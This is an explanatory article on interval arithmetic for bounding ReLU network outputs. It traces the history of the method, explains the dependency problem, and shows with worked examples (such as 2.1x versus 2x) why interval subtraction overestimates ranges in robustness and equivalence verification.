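# Interval arithmetic for neural networks, and why interval subtraction loses accuracy

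## What it means to bound a neural network's output

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. If one plank is between 2 and 3 metres long and another is between 5 and 7, the two laid end to end measure between 7 and 10 metres. The same method works on a neural network, which is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons. Given a range for each input, it gives a range that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. Researchers in neural network verification, who try to prove facts about networks mathematically, often use these ranges because they take little computation and always hold. However, the ranges are often far too wide. Subtraction is one of the main causes, because interval arithmetic treats two quantities computed from the same input as though they could vary independently.

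### A network small enough to do by hand

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer begins with an affine step: it multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The activation function considered here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each entry of a layer's output belongs to one neuron. The last layer often omits the ReLU so that its outputs can be negative. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines ReLU networks this way and notes that convolutional networks, a common kind for images, fit the same description if every missing connection is given a weight of 0. Training sets the weights and biases, and the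 questions below concern a network that has already been trained.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example with two inputs, two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (0.5, 0.5), the first neuron receives 1 and passes on 1, the second receives 0 and passes on 0, and the output is 1. At (1, 0), both neurons pass on 1 and the output is 2.

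### Why testing is not enough

Each such evaluation shows the network's output at only one input. Bollig gives a slightly larger network, with three ReLU neurons and weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and evaluates it at three inputs. It maps (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79. Each output is close to the larger of the two inputs, but this pattern fails at (−100, −100), where all three neurons are off and the output is just the final bias, 0.07.

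One might reply that the tester should have tried some negative numbers. More tests do help, but they don't change the situation in principle, as a network with a single input x shows:

h(x) = 1000·ReLU(x − 0.501) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.502) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.503)

This function is 0 everywhere except between 0.501 and 0.503, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Testing it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gives 101 zeros. A finer grid would find the spike, but larger weights would make a narrower one. Samples would be enough if we also had a proven limit on how steeply the output can change, but proving that limit means proving a claim about every input.

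*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that an earlier method replaced a continuous region with a finite set of points, so its guarantees hold only if the points represent the region correctly. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states more generally that testing, and deliberate attacks that search for bad inputs, "cannot guarantee the absence of errors".

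### Intervals, boxes and sound bounds

An interval [a, b] is the set of all numbers from a lower bound a to an upper bound b. Its width is b − a and its radius is half of that, so [0, 3] has width 3 and radius 1.5. A box is one interval for each coordinate of a vector. For example, the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] contains every input (x₁, x₂) with both entries between 0 and 1. A box cannot represent a relation between its coordinates. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) illustrates this with the points (x, x) for x between 0 and 1, which form a diagonal line. The smallest box containing that line is the unit square, which also contains points off the line, such as (0, 1).

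The exact range of a function is the smallest interval that contains every value it takes on the permitted inputs. For the two-neuron network f on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], the sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the network outputs 2x₁. Otherwise the second neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs x₁ + x₂. In both cases the network's output lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), so the exact range is [0, 2].

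A bound is sound if no permitted input can violate it, though it may be wider than the exact range. We can bound f quickly by adding the ranges of its two neurons. On the box, the first neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2 and the second a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies in [0, 3]. (Athavale and colleagues get the same interval with a more refined method.) No input produces an output of 3, because the first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second reaches 1 only at (1, 0). We added the two maxima as if one input could produce both.

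Overestimation is the amount by which a sound bound exceeds the exact range. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan et al., 2026) measures it separately at each end, as the upper bound minus the true maximum and the true minimum minus the lower bound. For f, overestimation is 1 at the upper end and 0 at the lower end.

Suppose an engineer needs to know that the output of f stays at or below some limit for every input in the box. If the limit is 4, the bound [0, 3] proves the claim without testing any inputs. If the limit is 2.5, the claim is true because the output never exceeds 2, but [0, 3] is too wide to prove it. If the limit is 1.5, the claim is false, and the input (1, 1) is a counterexample because it is in the box and its output is 2. An engineer with only the interval [0, 3] can't tell the second case from the third.

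A sound bound therefore never certifies a false claim, but if it is too wide, it can fail to prove a true one. Albarghouthi explains that verification requires soundness because a proof about every permitted input is worthless if the bound leaves out even one output the network can produce. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, the interval [−1000, 1000] is also a sound bound for f on this box, but it is too wide to be of much use.

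### Three questions about differences

Bounds are most often used to check whether a classifier's answer stays the same near a given input. A classifier computes one score per class and, by the usual convention, picks the class with the highest score. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. These inputs form a box of radius δ around x. For a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, with brightness from 0 to 1 and each pixel allowed to change by 0.1, the box has 784 intervals, one per pixel.

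*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) writes this condition in terms of margins. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one other class for the same input. A positive lower bound on every margin over the whole box proves local robustness, because no other class can then outscore the correct one.

Another question is whether two networks behave alike. Companies and researchers compress large networks to run on weaker hardware, by deleting connections (pruning) or storing the weights with fewer digits, and want to know that the small network still behaves like the large one. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, remark that most compression techniques rest on empirical evidence alone. They study ε-equivalence, which holds when the size of f₁(x)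 − f₂(x), the difference between the two networks' outputs, stays below ε for every input x in a chosen region. A looser version for classifiers, Top-1 equivalence, requires only that both networks rank the same class first.

The choice of region matters. Albarghouthi points out that two different networks will almost never agree on every possible image, and that requiring them to is rather pointless because most combinations of pixels are noise that nobody wants to classify. He suggests requiring agreement only on images close to those in some finite collection.

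Local robustness is similarly limited because it covers only the surroundings of inputs chosen in advance. Global robustness requires a network to give similar outputs on any two similar inputs. In the formulation of Katz and colleagues, whenever x and x′ differ by at most δ in each coordinate, each output at x must differ from the corresponding output at x′ by at most ε. They check this by placing two copies of the network side by side, one for each input. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small box, so in 2017 they could prove global robustness only for small networks. Athavale and colleagues later reported that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while global verifiers before their own handled tens at most.

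All three questions concern the difference between two quantities, which may be two scores of one network, the outputs of two networks on one input, or the outputs of one network on two neighbouring inputs. Bounding the two quantities separately and then subtracting can give a bound that is much too loose, even when both separate bounds are exact. For example, if two inputs to the small network f differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, their outputs differ by at most 0.2, but the exact output range [0, 2] alone implies only that they differ by at most 2.

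### Why exact answers are expensive

Finding the exact range of f took two cases. The same approach works in principle for any ReLU network. Once each ReLU is fixed as on (input positive) or off, the network becomes an affine function subject to linear inequalities, which standard linear programming handles efficiently. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and Katz and colleagues observe that for a solver that simply enumerates the cases, their number grows exponentially in practice as well as in theory.

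Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids many of the splits. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. One property required the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory to stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took roughly 110 hours of computation and about 1.5 million case splits in total, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, though these networks are tiny by current standards.

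Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm will remove the difficulty altogether. Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input produces an output that meets the constraints. A "yes" therefore has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly, but a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. For example, it used an input as the certificate without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by using the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate instead.

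Restricting the shape of the network hardly makes the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but useful networks don't stay within such a limit.

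The complexity class depends on how the question is posed. Finding an input that violates a property is typically NP-complete. Proving that no such input exists is then coNP-complete, where a counterexample serves as a short certificate for a "no" answer. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that proving ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved the same for Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*.

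These results describe the worst case, and many instances are easy. Still, they explain why so much work goes into bounds that are sound and quick to compute but not exact. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the method that requires the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes a box through the network one layer at a time using interval arithmetic. Exact solvers can also use such bounds. Albarghouthi describes how a solver can first compute an interval for the input of each ReLU. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the solver can replace the ReLU with a linear function and skip the case split. On the unit square, the input to the first neuron of f lies in [0, 2], so that neuron needs no split, and two cases remain out of four.

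## Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem, 1950s to 1990s

Mathematicians developed interval arithmetic in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before neural network verification, to control errors in numerical computation. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation, and its input data are often measurements that contain errors. Interval arithmetic represents each number by a lower and an upper bound and calculates with those bounds, so the final pair shows how far off the answer can be.

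Archimedes enclosed π between two bounds by drawing polygons inside and outside a circle. The Reliable Computing bibliography *Early Papers on Interval Computations* lists more recent forerunners. Vladimir Bradis stated rules for intervals of positive numbers in 1927, P. S. Dwyer treated closed intervals that could include negative numbers, and the Polish mathematician Mieczysław Warmus developed the subject further in the 1950s. The Japanese mathematician Teruo Sunaga then built a whole method on interval arithmetic in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958). According to *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations* (Anguelov and Markov, 2018), Sunaga combined the interval operations with directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and applied them to standard procedures such as Newton's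 method for solving equations.

Sunaga's paper had few readers at first. The American mathematician Ramon Moore made the subject widely known with his book *Interval Analysis* (1966), which grew out of his 1962 doctoral thesis at Stanford. It isn't clear how much Moore owed to Sunaga. The obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* dates Moore's own idea to 1958, the year he joined the Lockheed research laboratories. Anguelov and Markov report that Sunaga's paper reached Moore and his supervisor George Forsythe shortly after it appeared, but their evidence is a private communication. Moore, R. Baker Kearfott and Michael Cloud later wrote a successor to the 1966 book, *Introduction to Interval Analysis* (2009).

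### Keeping track of errors

Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, shows the original purpose of interval arithmetic with the integrals Iₙ = (1/e)∫xⁿeˣ dx for x from 0 to 1, which all lie between 0 and 1. The first is I₀ = 0.63212..., and the others follow from Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁. If I₀ is rounded to 0.63, this formula gives I₇ = 10.8 even with no further errors, although the true value is about 0.112.

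The calculation with ordinary numbers gives no warning of this. With intervals, Moore starts from [0.63, 0.64], which contains the true I₀, and gets [0.36, 0.37] for I₁, [0.26, 0.28] for I₂ and finally [−39.6, 10.8] for I₇. Step n multiplies the width by n, so after seven steps it has grown by a factor of 7! = 5040. The formula really does magnify an error in I₀ by that factor, so this growth is not overestimation. Running the formula backwards divides the error by the same factor. From [0.11, 0.12] for I₇, Moore gets an interval for I₀ only 0.000002 wide.

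Moore also tells of a physicist who didn't believe his computer's results and suspected rounding errors. Rerunning the program in interval arithmetic showed that rounding had changed no result by more than one unit in the sixth digit. The fault was in the physicist's equations. Some of Moore's contemporaries argued that guaranteed bounds mean little when the equations are approximate, and proposed intervals that contain the answer with high probability instead. Moore thought this worth trying, but thought it would be very hard to say what the probability meant.

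People soon began to use the bounds for range analysis as well, the task described in the previous section of bounding a function over a whole region of inputs. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) remark in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* that people often use such methods more for range analysis than for bounding computation errors.

### The rules

*Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) defines each operation on two intervals as the set of all results of applying it to one number from each. For the basic operations, this set is also an interval, and its endpoints depend only on the endpoints of the original two.

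| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] | [5, 7] + [2, 3] = [7, 10] |
| Subtraction | [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] | [5, 7] − [2, 3] = [2, 5] |
| Multiplication by a constant k ≥ 0 | k·[a, b] = [ka, kb] | 3·[2, 3] = [6, 9] |
| Multiplication by a constant k < 0 | k·[a, b] = [kb, ka] | −2·[2, 3] = [−6, −4] |
| Multiplication | smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−1, 2]·[3, 4] = [−4, 8] |
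| Division, if [c, d] does not contain 0 | [a, b]·[1/d, 1/c] | [2, 3]/[4, 5] = [0.4, 0.75] |

The subtraction rule follows from two facts about inequalities. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Multiplying by −1 reverses an inequality, so −y lies between −d and −c. Adding this to the bounds on x gives

a − d ≤ x − y ≤ b − c.

The difference x − y can reach both ends of the interval if x and y can vary independently. It is smallest when x = a and y = d, and largest when x = b and y = c.

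Subtracting the interval [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c]. The width of the result is (b − c) − (a − d) = (b − a) + (d − c), the sum of the two original widths. Addition also sums the widths, so neither operation can produce a result narrower than either operand. Multiplying an interval by a constant k multiplies its width by |k|, which reduces the width only if k is between −1 and 1.

### Why composed results are sound

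A network applies thousands of these operations in a row, and its final bounds must hold for the whole chain. The inclusion theorem guarantees this. It covers any formula f that combines variables using the basic operations and standard functions. Evaluating f by the interval rules, with an interval in place of each variable, gives a result that contains f(x) for every choice of values x from those intervals, provided the evaluation involves no forbidden step, such as division by an interval containing 0.

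The proof uses a property that Moore calls inclusion monotonicity. If an operand is widened to an interval that contains it, the new result contains the old one, because every pair of numbers from the old operands is still available in the new ones. For a particular input x, treating each coordinate as an interval of width 0 reproduces ordinary arithmetic and gives exactly f(x). If we widen these intervals to the full input intervals, the result of each step contains the result it had before, so the final interval contains f(x). Rounding outwards on a computer widens the intervals a little more, which preserves soundness.

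The theorem does not limit how wide the result can be. Alefeld and Mayer call the inclusion the fundamental property behind nearly all applications of interval arithmetic, then immediately give an example in which the computed interval is four times as wide as the exact range.

### Subtraction does not undo addition

The previous section's two planks, one 5 to 7 metres long and the other 2 to 3 metres, measure 7 to 10 metres when laid end to end. If the shorter plank is taken away, the remaining one is still 5 to 7 metres long, but the subtraction rule gives [7, 10] − [2, 3] = [4, 8]. The upper end of 8 comes from subtracting 2 metres from a total of 10, although the total is 10 only if the shorter plank measures 3 metres.

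Subtracting an interval from itself is the extreme case. For X = [0, 1], the rule gives X − X = [−1, 1], but x − x is 0 for every x. Alefeld and Mayer put this algebraically by saying that an interval of positive width has no additive inverse. Adding another interval adds its width, so the sum can never be 0. The distributive law fails for the same reason. With X = [−1, 1], the product X·(1 − 1) is 0, but X·1 − X·1 is [−2, 2].

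The subtraction rule gives the exact range of x − y when x and y vary independently. It treats x − x the same way because an interval records only two endpoints. Quantities computed from the same input are dependent operands, which means that not every pair of their values can occur together. The dependency problem is the overestimation that arises when interval arithmetic treats them as independent. It affects 2.1x − 2x in the same way as x − x.

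In 1968, Moore described the dependency problem, in which interval evaluation treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, so errors that should cancel in a subtraction do not. He gave the example of inverting large matrices by Gaussian elimination, which uses the same numbers repeatedly and subtracts often. In experiments, the interval bounds for this method were about as pessimistic as an estimate that John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine had derived without running the computation. For a matrix with 150 rows, that estimate allowed for the loss of 12 decimal digits, though actual errors are often much smaller.

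### When the interval is exact

Alefeld and Mayer credit Moore's 1966 book with a condition under which the dependency problem cannot occur. If a formula defines a continuous function and each variable occurs in it at most once, interval evaluation gives the exact range. When no variable repeats, the two operands of every operation depend on separate sets of variables, so every pair of their values can occur together and each interval operation gives the exact range of its results.

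Continuity matters because the range of a discontinuous function can have gaps that an interval fills in. For example, let s(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. On [−1, 1], s takes only the values 0 and 1, but the smallest interval containing both is [0, 1]. The expression (s(x) − ½)² therefore always equals ¼, but interval evaluation gives [0, ¼], even though x occurs only once. ReLU is continuous, so ReLU networks don't have this problem.

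Alefeld and Mayer illustrate the theorem with x/(1 − x) for x in [2, 3]. The denominator lies in [−2, −1], so interval division gives [2, 3]/[−2, −1] = [−3, −1]. For x ≠ 0, the function can also be written as 1/(1/x − 1), in which x occurs once. This form gives [−2, −1.5], the exact range.

The function x − x² on [0, 1] shows how much the choice of formula matters. Its exact range is [0, ¼], with the maximum at x = ½, but interval arithmetic gives four different intervals for four equivalent formulas.

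| Formula | Interval for x in [0, 1] | Width |
|---|---|---|
| x − x² | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] | 1 |
| ¼ − (x − ½)(x − ½) | [0, ½] | ½ |
| ¼ − (x − ½)² | [0, ¼] | ¼ |

Only the last formula contains x once. Its result differs from that of the formula above it because the multiplication rule treats the two factors (x − ½) as independent, and so allows a product of −½ and ½, while the rule for squares excludes negative results. *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks* (Csendes, 2024) introduces the dependency problem using the same function with its sign reversed, x² − x. The plain formula there gives an interval eight times as wide as the exact range.

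Interval arithmetic can give an exact result even when a variable is repeated. For example, evaluating x + x on [0, 1] gives [0, 2], which is the exact range. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for exactness but not necessary.

### Addition can lose accuracy too

Interval addition can lose accuracy just as subtraction can. For x in [0, 1], the sum x + (−x) gives [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1], the same result as x − x, although both expressions always equal 0. Subtraction can also be exact, as in x − (−x), which gives [0, 1] − [−1, 0] = [0, 2], the true range of 2x.

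The accuracy of interval addition and subtraction depends on whether the operands reach the relevant extremes at the same input. The upper bound for a sum f(x) + g(x) adds the maximum of f to the maximum of g, so it is exact only if a single input maximises both. The bound was not exact for the two-neuron network in the previous section, because its neurons reached their maxima at different corners of the box. For a difference f(x) − g(x), the upper bound is exact only if a single input maximises f and minimises g. If f and g rise and fall together, no such input exists unless one of them is constant.

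*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which interval addition produces much too wide a range. The example adds 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. The first expression lies in [−2, 4] and the second in [−3, 5], so the interval sum is [−5, 9]. But the x and y terms cancel, so the true sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3].

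Subtraction is still the usual cause, because people mostly subtract quantities that they expect to be similar, such as two measurements of the same object or the outputs of a large network and its compressed copy. Such quantities tend to vary together. Inside a network, the distinction between addition and subtraction largely disappears, since a negative weight turns an addition into a subtraction. Csendes notes that ReLU networks never multiply one input-dependent value by another, so their dependency problem comes entirely from these sums and differences.

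### Remedies before neural networks

Rewriting the formula costs nothing at run time when it works. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, still rely on it. To prove that a controlled system is stable, they need to show that a certain expression is never positive. In simplified notation it is

u²w + wu² + uv + vu + u²,

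with u in [0.5, 1], v in [−2, −1.5] and w in [−1, 1]. Evaluated as it stands, it gives [−5.75, 1.5], which proves nothing. The equivalent formula 2u(v + u(w + ½)) gives [−5, 0], which completes the proof, even though u still occurs twice. Unfortunately, as Alefeld and Mayer point out, few expressions can be rearranged so that every variable occurs only once.

Subdivision, which needs no algebra, divides the input region into smaller parts, bounds the function on each and takes the union of the results. Papers on network verification call this input splitting. For x − x² on [0, 1], two halves give [−0.5, 0.75], ten parts give [−0.1, 0.35] and a hundred parts give [−0.01, 0.26]. The overestimation at each end is 1/k for an even number k of parts. Moore proved in his book that subdivision can bring the bounds for any rational function arbitrarily close to the exact range, if the computation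 carries enough digits. But dividing each of n inputs into k parts produces kⁿ boxes, so halving the range of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

Centred forms bound a function's change from its value at a fixed point z. The most common is the mean-value form. By the mean value theorem, f(x) = f(z) + f′(t)·(x − z) for some t between z and x, so the exact range of f over X lies within f(z) + f′(X)·(X − z), where f′(X) is an interval containing all values of the derivative on X. The large term f(z) is a single number, so all the width comes from the product of f′(X) and the small deviation X − z.

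For x − x² on [0, 1] with z = ½, the derivative 1 − 2x lies in [−1, 1], and the mean-value form gives ¼ + [−1, 1]·[−½, ½] = [−¼, ¾]. This is half as wide as the plain formula's result and the same width as that of x(1 − x). The advantage over the plain formula grows on narrow intervals. On [0.49, 0.51] the exact range is [0.2499, 0.25]. The plain formula gives [0.2299, 0.2699], which is 400 times as wide as the exact range, while the mean-value form gives [0.2498, 0.2502], which is four times as wide. The plain formula's overestimation shrinks in proportion to the width of the input interval, and that of a centred form, such as the mean-value form, shrinks in proportion to the square of the width. According to Alefeld and Mayer, Peter Hertling proved that no form can improve on this quadratic rate in general.

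Affine arithmetic addresses the dependency problem more directly by recording where each uncertainty came from. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic*, introduced it for computer graphics, where they wanted to avoid what they called the "error explosion" of interval arithmetic. Affine arithmetic represents a quantity by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms:

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + ... + xₙεₙ

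Each noise term εᵢ stands for an unknown number in [−1, 1]. Quantities that depend on the same source of uncertainty share a noise term, which records a dependence that an interval does not. An input x in [0, 1] becomes ½ + ½ε₁. Subtracting x from itself subtracts the coefficients, which gives 0 + 0·ε₁, or exactly 0. In Krukowski and colleagues' example, the terms for x and y cancel in the same way and leave the exact interval [1, 3]. Apart from rounding, affine arithmetic is exact for any calculation that only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants.

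Multiplication produces products of noise terms, which don't fit the affine format. The standard rule keeps the linear part and replaces all the products with one new noise term large enough to cover them. De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in a talk also titled *Affine Arithmetic*, use the example (10 + x)(10 − x) for x in [−2, 2]. The exact range is [96, 100], but interval arithmetic computes [8, 12]·[8, 12] = [64, 144], which is 20 times as wide. In affine arithmetic x is 2ε₁, and the product is 100 − 4ε₁² because the linear terms, +20ε₁ and −20ε₁, cancel. Replacing 4ε₁² with 4ε₂, where ε₂ is a new, independent noise term, gives [96, 104], which is twice as wide as the exact range. Applied to x − x² on [0, 1], the same rule gives [0, ½] without rewriting the formula.

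Stolfi and de Figueiredo state that affine arithmetic, like a centred form, generally has an error proportional to the square of the input width. If several quantities share noise terms, the set of values they can take together is a zonotope, a shape that network verifiers adopted much later. Affine arithmetic requires more computation than interval arithmetic because an affine form needs a coefficient for every noise term, and each nonlinear operation can add another term, while an interval always consists of two numbers. Comba and Stolfi acknowledged this in 1993 but expected the gain in accuracy to justify the extra computation in many applications.

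## A worked example with 2.1x and 2x

One way to compress a network is to round its weights to whole numbers, which turns a weight of 2.1 into 2. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses these two numbers to show how much accuracy interval subtraction can lose. Its functions are f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x for x in [−1, 1], where f′ is a second function, not the derivative of f.

The rule for multiplying by a constant gives [−2.1, 2.1] for f and [−2, 2] for f′, and both intervals are exact. Subtracting them gives

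[−2.1, 2.1] − [−2, 2] = [−2.1 − 2, 2.1 + 2] = [−4.1, 4.1].

But 2.1x − 2x is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the computed interval is 41 times as wide as the exact range. The two functions are ε-equivalent for any ε above 0.1, but interval subtraction can prove this only for ε above 4.1. A bound of 4.1 on the rounding error has no practical use here because neither function outputs a number larger than 2.1.

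Paulsen and colleagues explain that the calculation doesn't account for 2.1x and 2x using the same x. They also write that interval addition loses no accuracy, but the previous section showed that it can, and computing 2.1x + (−2x) gives [−4.1, 4.1] again.

### A rectangle and a line segment

If we plot 2.1x on the horizontal axis and 2x on the vertical axis, their intervals form a rectangle 4.2 wide and 4 high. Interval subtraction computes its bounds as if every point in this rectangle were possible. But both values come from the same x, so the possible points form only the diagonal from the lower left corner, (−2.1, −2), to the upper right corner, (2.1, 2).

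The computed maximum of 4.1 comes from the lower right corner, (2.1, −2). This point is impossible because x would have to be 1 in the first function and −1 in the second. The minimum of −4.1 comes from the opposite corner, which is impossible for the same reason. On the segment, the two values rise at almost the same rate, so their difference changes only from −0.1 at one end to 0.1 at the other.

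Suppose a faulty compression program had flipped the sign of the weight and produced −2x. The rectangle would be the same, but the segment would run along the other diagonal, through the two extreme corners. The difference would be 4.1x, whose exact range is [−4.1, 4.1]. Interval subtraction therefore gives the same bound for a good copy of the function and for one that gets the sign of every nonzero output wrong.

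### The general formula

Let x range over any interval of width w, and compare ax with bx. The two intervals have widths |a|w and |b|w, and subtraction adds them:

- computed width: (|a| + |b|)w
- exact width, from (a − b)x: |a − b|w
- ratio, if a and b differ: (|a| + |b|) / |a − b|

For 2.1 and 2, the ratio is 4.1/0.1 = 41. The input interval's width w cancels, and its position does not appear in the formula. For example, if x is in [1, 3], then 2.1x is in [2.1, 6.3] and 2x is in [2, 6]. Interval subtraction gives [−3.9, 4.3], which has width 8.2. The exact range is [0.1, 0.3], which has width 0.2, so the ratio is again 41.

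This loss of accuracy can make a robustness proof fail. Suppose 2.1x and 2x are a classifier's scores for two classes. For every x in [1, 3], the first class has the higher score, by at least 0.1. Interval subtraction gives a lower bound of −3.9 on this margin, so it can't prove that the first class always scores higher.

The table keeps a at 2.1 and x in [−1, 1], and varies b.

| b | Exact width | Computed width | Ratio |
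|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 41 |
| 2.09 | 0.02 | 8.38 | 419 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 8.4 | none |

If a and b have opposite signs, |a − b| equals |a| + |b| and interval subtraction loses no accuracy. If they have the same sign, it always loses some, and the ratio of |a| + |b| to |a − b| grows without limit as b approaches a. The relative loss is therefore greatest for the most faithful compressed copies. The ratio is 199 for a copy whose weight is 1% smaller than the original and 1,999 for one whose weight is 0.1% smaller.

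As b approaches a, the overestimation hardly changes in absolute terms, but the ratio grows without bound because the exact range shrinks toward zero width. When a is larger than b and both are positive, the computed interval extends beyond the exact range by bw at each end. This excess is 4 for 2.1x and 2x on both [−1, 1] and [1, 3], and 4.18 for 2.1x and 2.09x.

### Why the endpoints cannot repair the loss

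No sound subtraction rule that uses only the operands' four endpoints can give a narrower interval than the ordinary rule. Suppose both operands are [−1, 1]. They could be the intervals of x and x, whose difference is always 0, or of x and −x, whose difference is 2x and fills [−2, 2]. A rule that uses only endpoints must return the same answer in both cases, so to be sound its answer must contain [−2, 2], which is the interval the ordinary rule returns.

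The argument works for any two intervals [a, b] and [c, d]. As t goes from 0 to 1, a + (b − a)t rises through the first interval while d − (d − c)t falls through the second, and their difference goes from a − d to b − c. Interval subtraction is therefore the tightest sound rule that uses only the endpoints. A tighter bound requires information about how the operands depend on the input.

The IEEE standard for interval arithmetic contains an operation that looks like an exception, cancelMinus, which subtracts matching endpoints. Revol (2017), in *Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic*, defines cancelMinus(X, Y) as the unique interval Z for which Y + Z = X, provided that X = [a, b] is at least as wide as Y = [c, d]. The formula is [a − c, b − d].

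For 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1], this gives [−2.1 + 2, 2.1 − 2] = [−0.1, 0.1], the exact range. On [1, 3] it gives [0.1, 0.3], which is also exact. But for x and −x on [−1, 1] it gives [−1 + 1, 1 − 1] = [0, 0], although the true difference at x = 1 is 2. This is worse than a loose bound, because an engineer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that x and −x are the same function.

Unlike ordinary subtraction, cancelMinus is meant for recovering Z when X is already known to be the sum of Y and Z, according to IEEE's *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic* (2014). The two planks together measure [7, 10] metres and the shorter one measures [2, 3] metres, so cancelMinus gives [5, 7] metres for the other, where ordinary subtraction gave [4, 8]. The draft also mentions using the operation to find, for each interval in a long list, the sum of all the others. A program can add up the whole list once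 and then cancel each item separately from the total, instead of computing every sum from the beginning.

The pair 2.1x and 2x happens to fit this description. The first function is the second plus 0.1x, and the intervals add up correctly, since [−2, 2] + [−0.1, 0.1] = [−2.1, 2.1]. The pair x and −x doesn't fit. Here x equals −x plus 2x, but [−1, 1] + [−2, 2] is [−3, 3], not [−1, 1]. The condition on widths doesn't rule out this pair, since both operands have width 2.

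Subtracting matching endpoints can give wrong bounds even when both functions rise with x. On [0, 1], both x and ReLU(2x − 1) start at 0, never decrease and end at 1. Subtracting their matching endpoints gives [0, 0], but at x = ½ the first function is ½ and the second is 0, so the difference is ½. The method is safe if the difference itself only rises or only falls as x increases, but proving that requires knowledge of the difference, which is what we are trying to bound.

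The order of the operands also matters. For 2x − 2.1x, the first interval is narrower than the second, so the formula would give [0.1, −0.1], whose lower bound is above its upper bound. In this case, the draft requires software to return the whole real line.

The standard has safeguards against misuse. In the published version, IEEE (2015) limits the inclusion theorem, which guarantees that composed interval results are sound, to expressions without "non-arithmetic operations". The draft puts cancelMinus in that group and has software attach the label "trivial" to its results, which means that the label guarantees nothing about the function behind the interval. JuliaIntervals, a library for the programming language Julia, follows the same rule. (IEEE moved the standard to inactive status in March 2026.)

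Someone who can see both formulas can do better by replacing 2.1x − 2x with 0.1x before using any intervals. The draft describes the question of when such rewriting is valid as important for interval computation but outside the scope of the standard.

### How slowly splitting converges

To apply input splitting to this pair, divide [−1, 1] into n equal parts, each of width 2/n. The overestimation at each end is bw, so on each part it is 2 · 2/n = 4/n. The last part contains x = 1, where the true difference reaches its maximum of 0.1, and the upper bound for the whole region is therefore

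0.1 + 4/n.

By symmetry, the lower bound is −0.1 − 4/n.

| Parts n | Computed upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.11 |
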